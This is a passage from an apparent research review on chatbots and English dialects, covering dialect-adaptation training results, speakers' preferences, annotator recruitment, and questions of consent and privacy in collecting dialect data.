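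When the added pairs made up 14 per cent of the data, they had no detectable effect on features outside the training examples. At 33 per cent the model began to adapt, but badly. Depending on the run, it used the trained features 1.07 to 9.47 times as often as the Singlish users it was replying to, but less than half as often as the AAL users. It also used dialect in replies to people who had written in standard English.

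A more careful set of pairs trained the model to prefer answers that matched the user's density of dialect features over both standard answers and answers with dialect in every sentence. Other pairs favoured standard answers for users who wrote standard English. The model then adapted more, and users of standard English got almost no dialect. But replies to AAL users still had only 17 per cent of the user's density of dialect features, and some dialect remained even after an explicit request for standard English. The method met two of the five criteria the team had set in advance and had little effect on the larger Qwen3-8B.

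### What speakers want from a chatbot

Much of this research aims to make models write in dialect, which users may not want. A chatbot can understand a message in AAL and answer in standard English.

The case for being understood is stronger, because a misunderstood question gets a wrong answer in any variety. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found that models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, still reason less well about questions in AAL. To check whether the tokenizer was responsible, Yang made nine smaller models read the questions one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened for five models and narrowed for four, so bypassing the tokenizer in an already trained model is not a remedy. The experiment leaves open whether a model trained with a different tokenizer would do better, because Yang did not train any models.

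Whether people want to be answered in their own dialect depends on the setting. Sandoval and colleagues surveyed 104 Black Americans about situations such as customer service, email and text messages. Most answers favoured either mainstream English or an option to switch. Respondents usually chose mainstream English for email and were more accepting of automatic adaptation in text messages.

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots that used standard English with chatbots that used African American Language (AAL). They took 100 invented conversations with chatbots in roles such as doctor and teacher, and had three language models rewrite the chatbot's turns with low, medium or high amounts of AAL. Twelve university students who regularly used AAL rated the standard English version highest on every quality, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and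 suitability for the role.

The students may have disliked the models' imitation rather than AAL itself. The strongest versions contained more than three respellings per turn to suggest an accent, and students said that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the prompt specified a middle-aged woman. The students also read the conversations rather than taking part in them.

The results for speech were different. Eight students rated spoken versions, and the highest-rated combined an African American voice with standard English wording, ahead of the same wording in a standard American voice. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024) describes earlier research in which African American users had the strongest preference of any group for a chatbot that shared their racial identity. Users may therefore welcome a familiar voice or identity without wanting dialect grammar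 in written answers. Samples of eight and twelve students from one university are too small to settle the question for AAL speakers in general.

Speakers of other varieties have had even less say. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) predicts that speakers of South Tyrolean German will use Standard German with language technology, because most consider themselves proficient in it. It also notes that nobody has systematically studied uses for output in the dialect. People who have only had standard-language tools may use them without preferring them.

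### Recruiting speakers and collecting their speech

Choosing annotators by language background requires more than a location filter. Finch and colleagues asked volunteers whether they had grown up around AAL, how long and how often they had used it, and with whom. They accepted only frequent users with at least five years of recent use in three or more settings. Oh and colleagues recruited one Yoruba, one Igbo and one Hausa annotator for Nigerian English, so that no single ethnic group would define it. A data statement should record these details.

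Such recruitment is slow and expensive. Finch and colleagues accepted everyone who qualified and still lost participants during the study. Oh and colleagues say that paying native speakers to rewrite text by hand is effective but too expensive on a large scale. The recruited speakers mostly checked text or rules. None of these studies compared a chatbot trained on the preferences of annotators chosen by dialect with one trained on the preferences of the usual annotators, so the benefit of this remedy is still unmeasured.

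Collecting more authentic dialect also raises questions of consent. The *DiaLLM* team wanted to use more ICE varieties, but some of the groups that hold them did not reply. Permission from a corpus's owners is different from permission from the people whose language it contains. The ICE project dates from the 1990s, and people who agreed then to help linguists could not have considered whether a chatbot should learn to imitate them.

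Removing names from a transcript gives the speaker some privacy, but a recognisable voice can still identify someone. Finch and colleagues created their chatbot's African American voice from a short clip of an interviewee in the Corpus of Regional African American Language. Their discussion of ethics covers stereotypes and the evaluators' pay, but not whether the interviewee would have agreed to this use. They mention an earlier project that worked with a voice actor, who can agree to the purpose beforehand.

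Written text also needs protection. Kou and colleagues masked personal details before anyone viewed authentic messages, and did not republish AAL tweets whose licence did not address redistribution. Upweighting makes models more likely to memorise text, which makes privacy harder to protect because a story from a small community may identify its teller even without a name.

Misuse of dialect data may also harm the people who supply it. *DiaLLM* warns that a model that recognises dialects well could infer where users come from or which group they belong to. The same ability can help a developer interpret *prepone* correctly and help an employer or landlord screen applicants. Speakers need to know about both uses before they agree to contribute recordings or messages.
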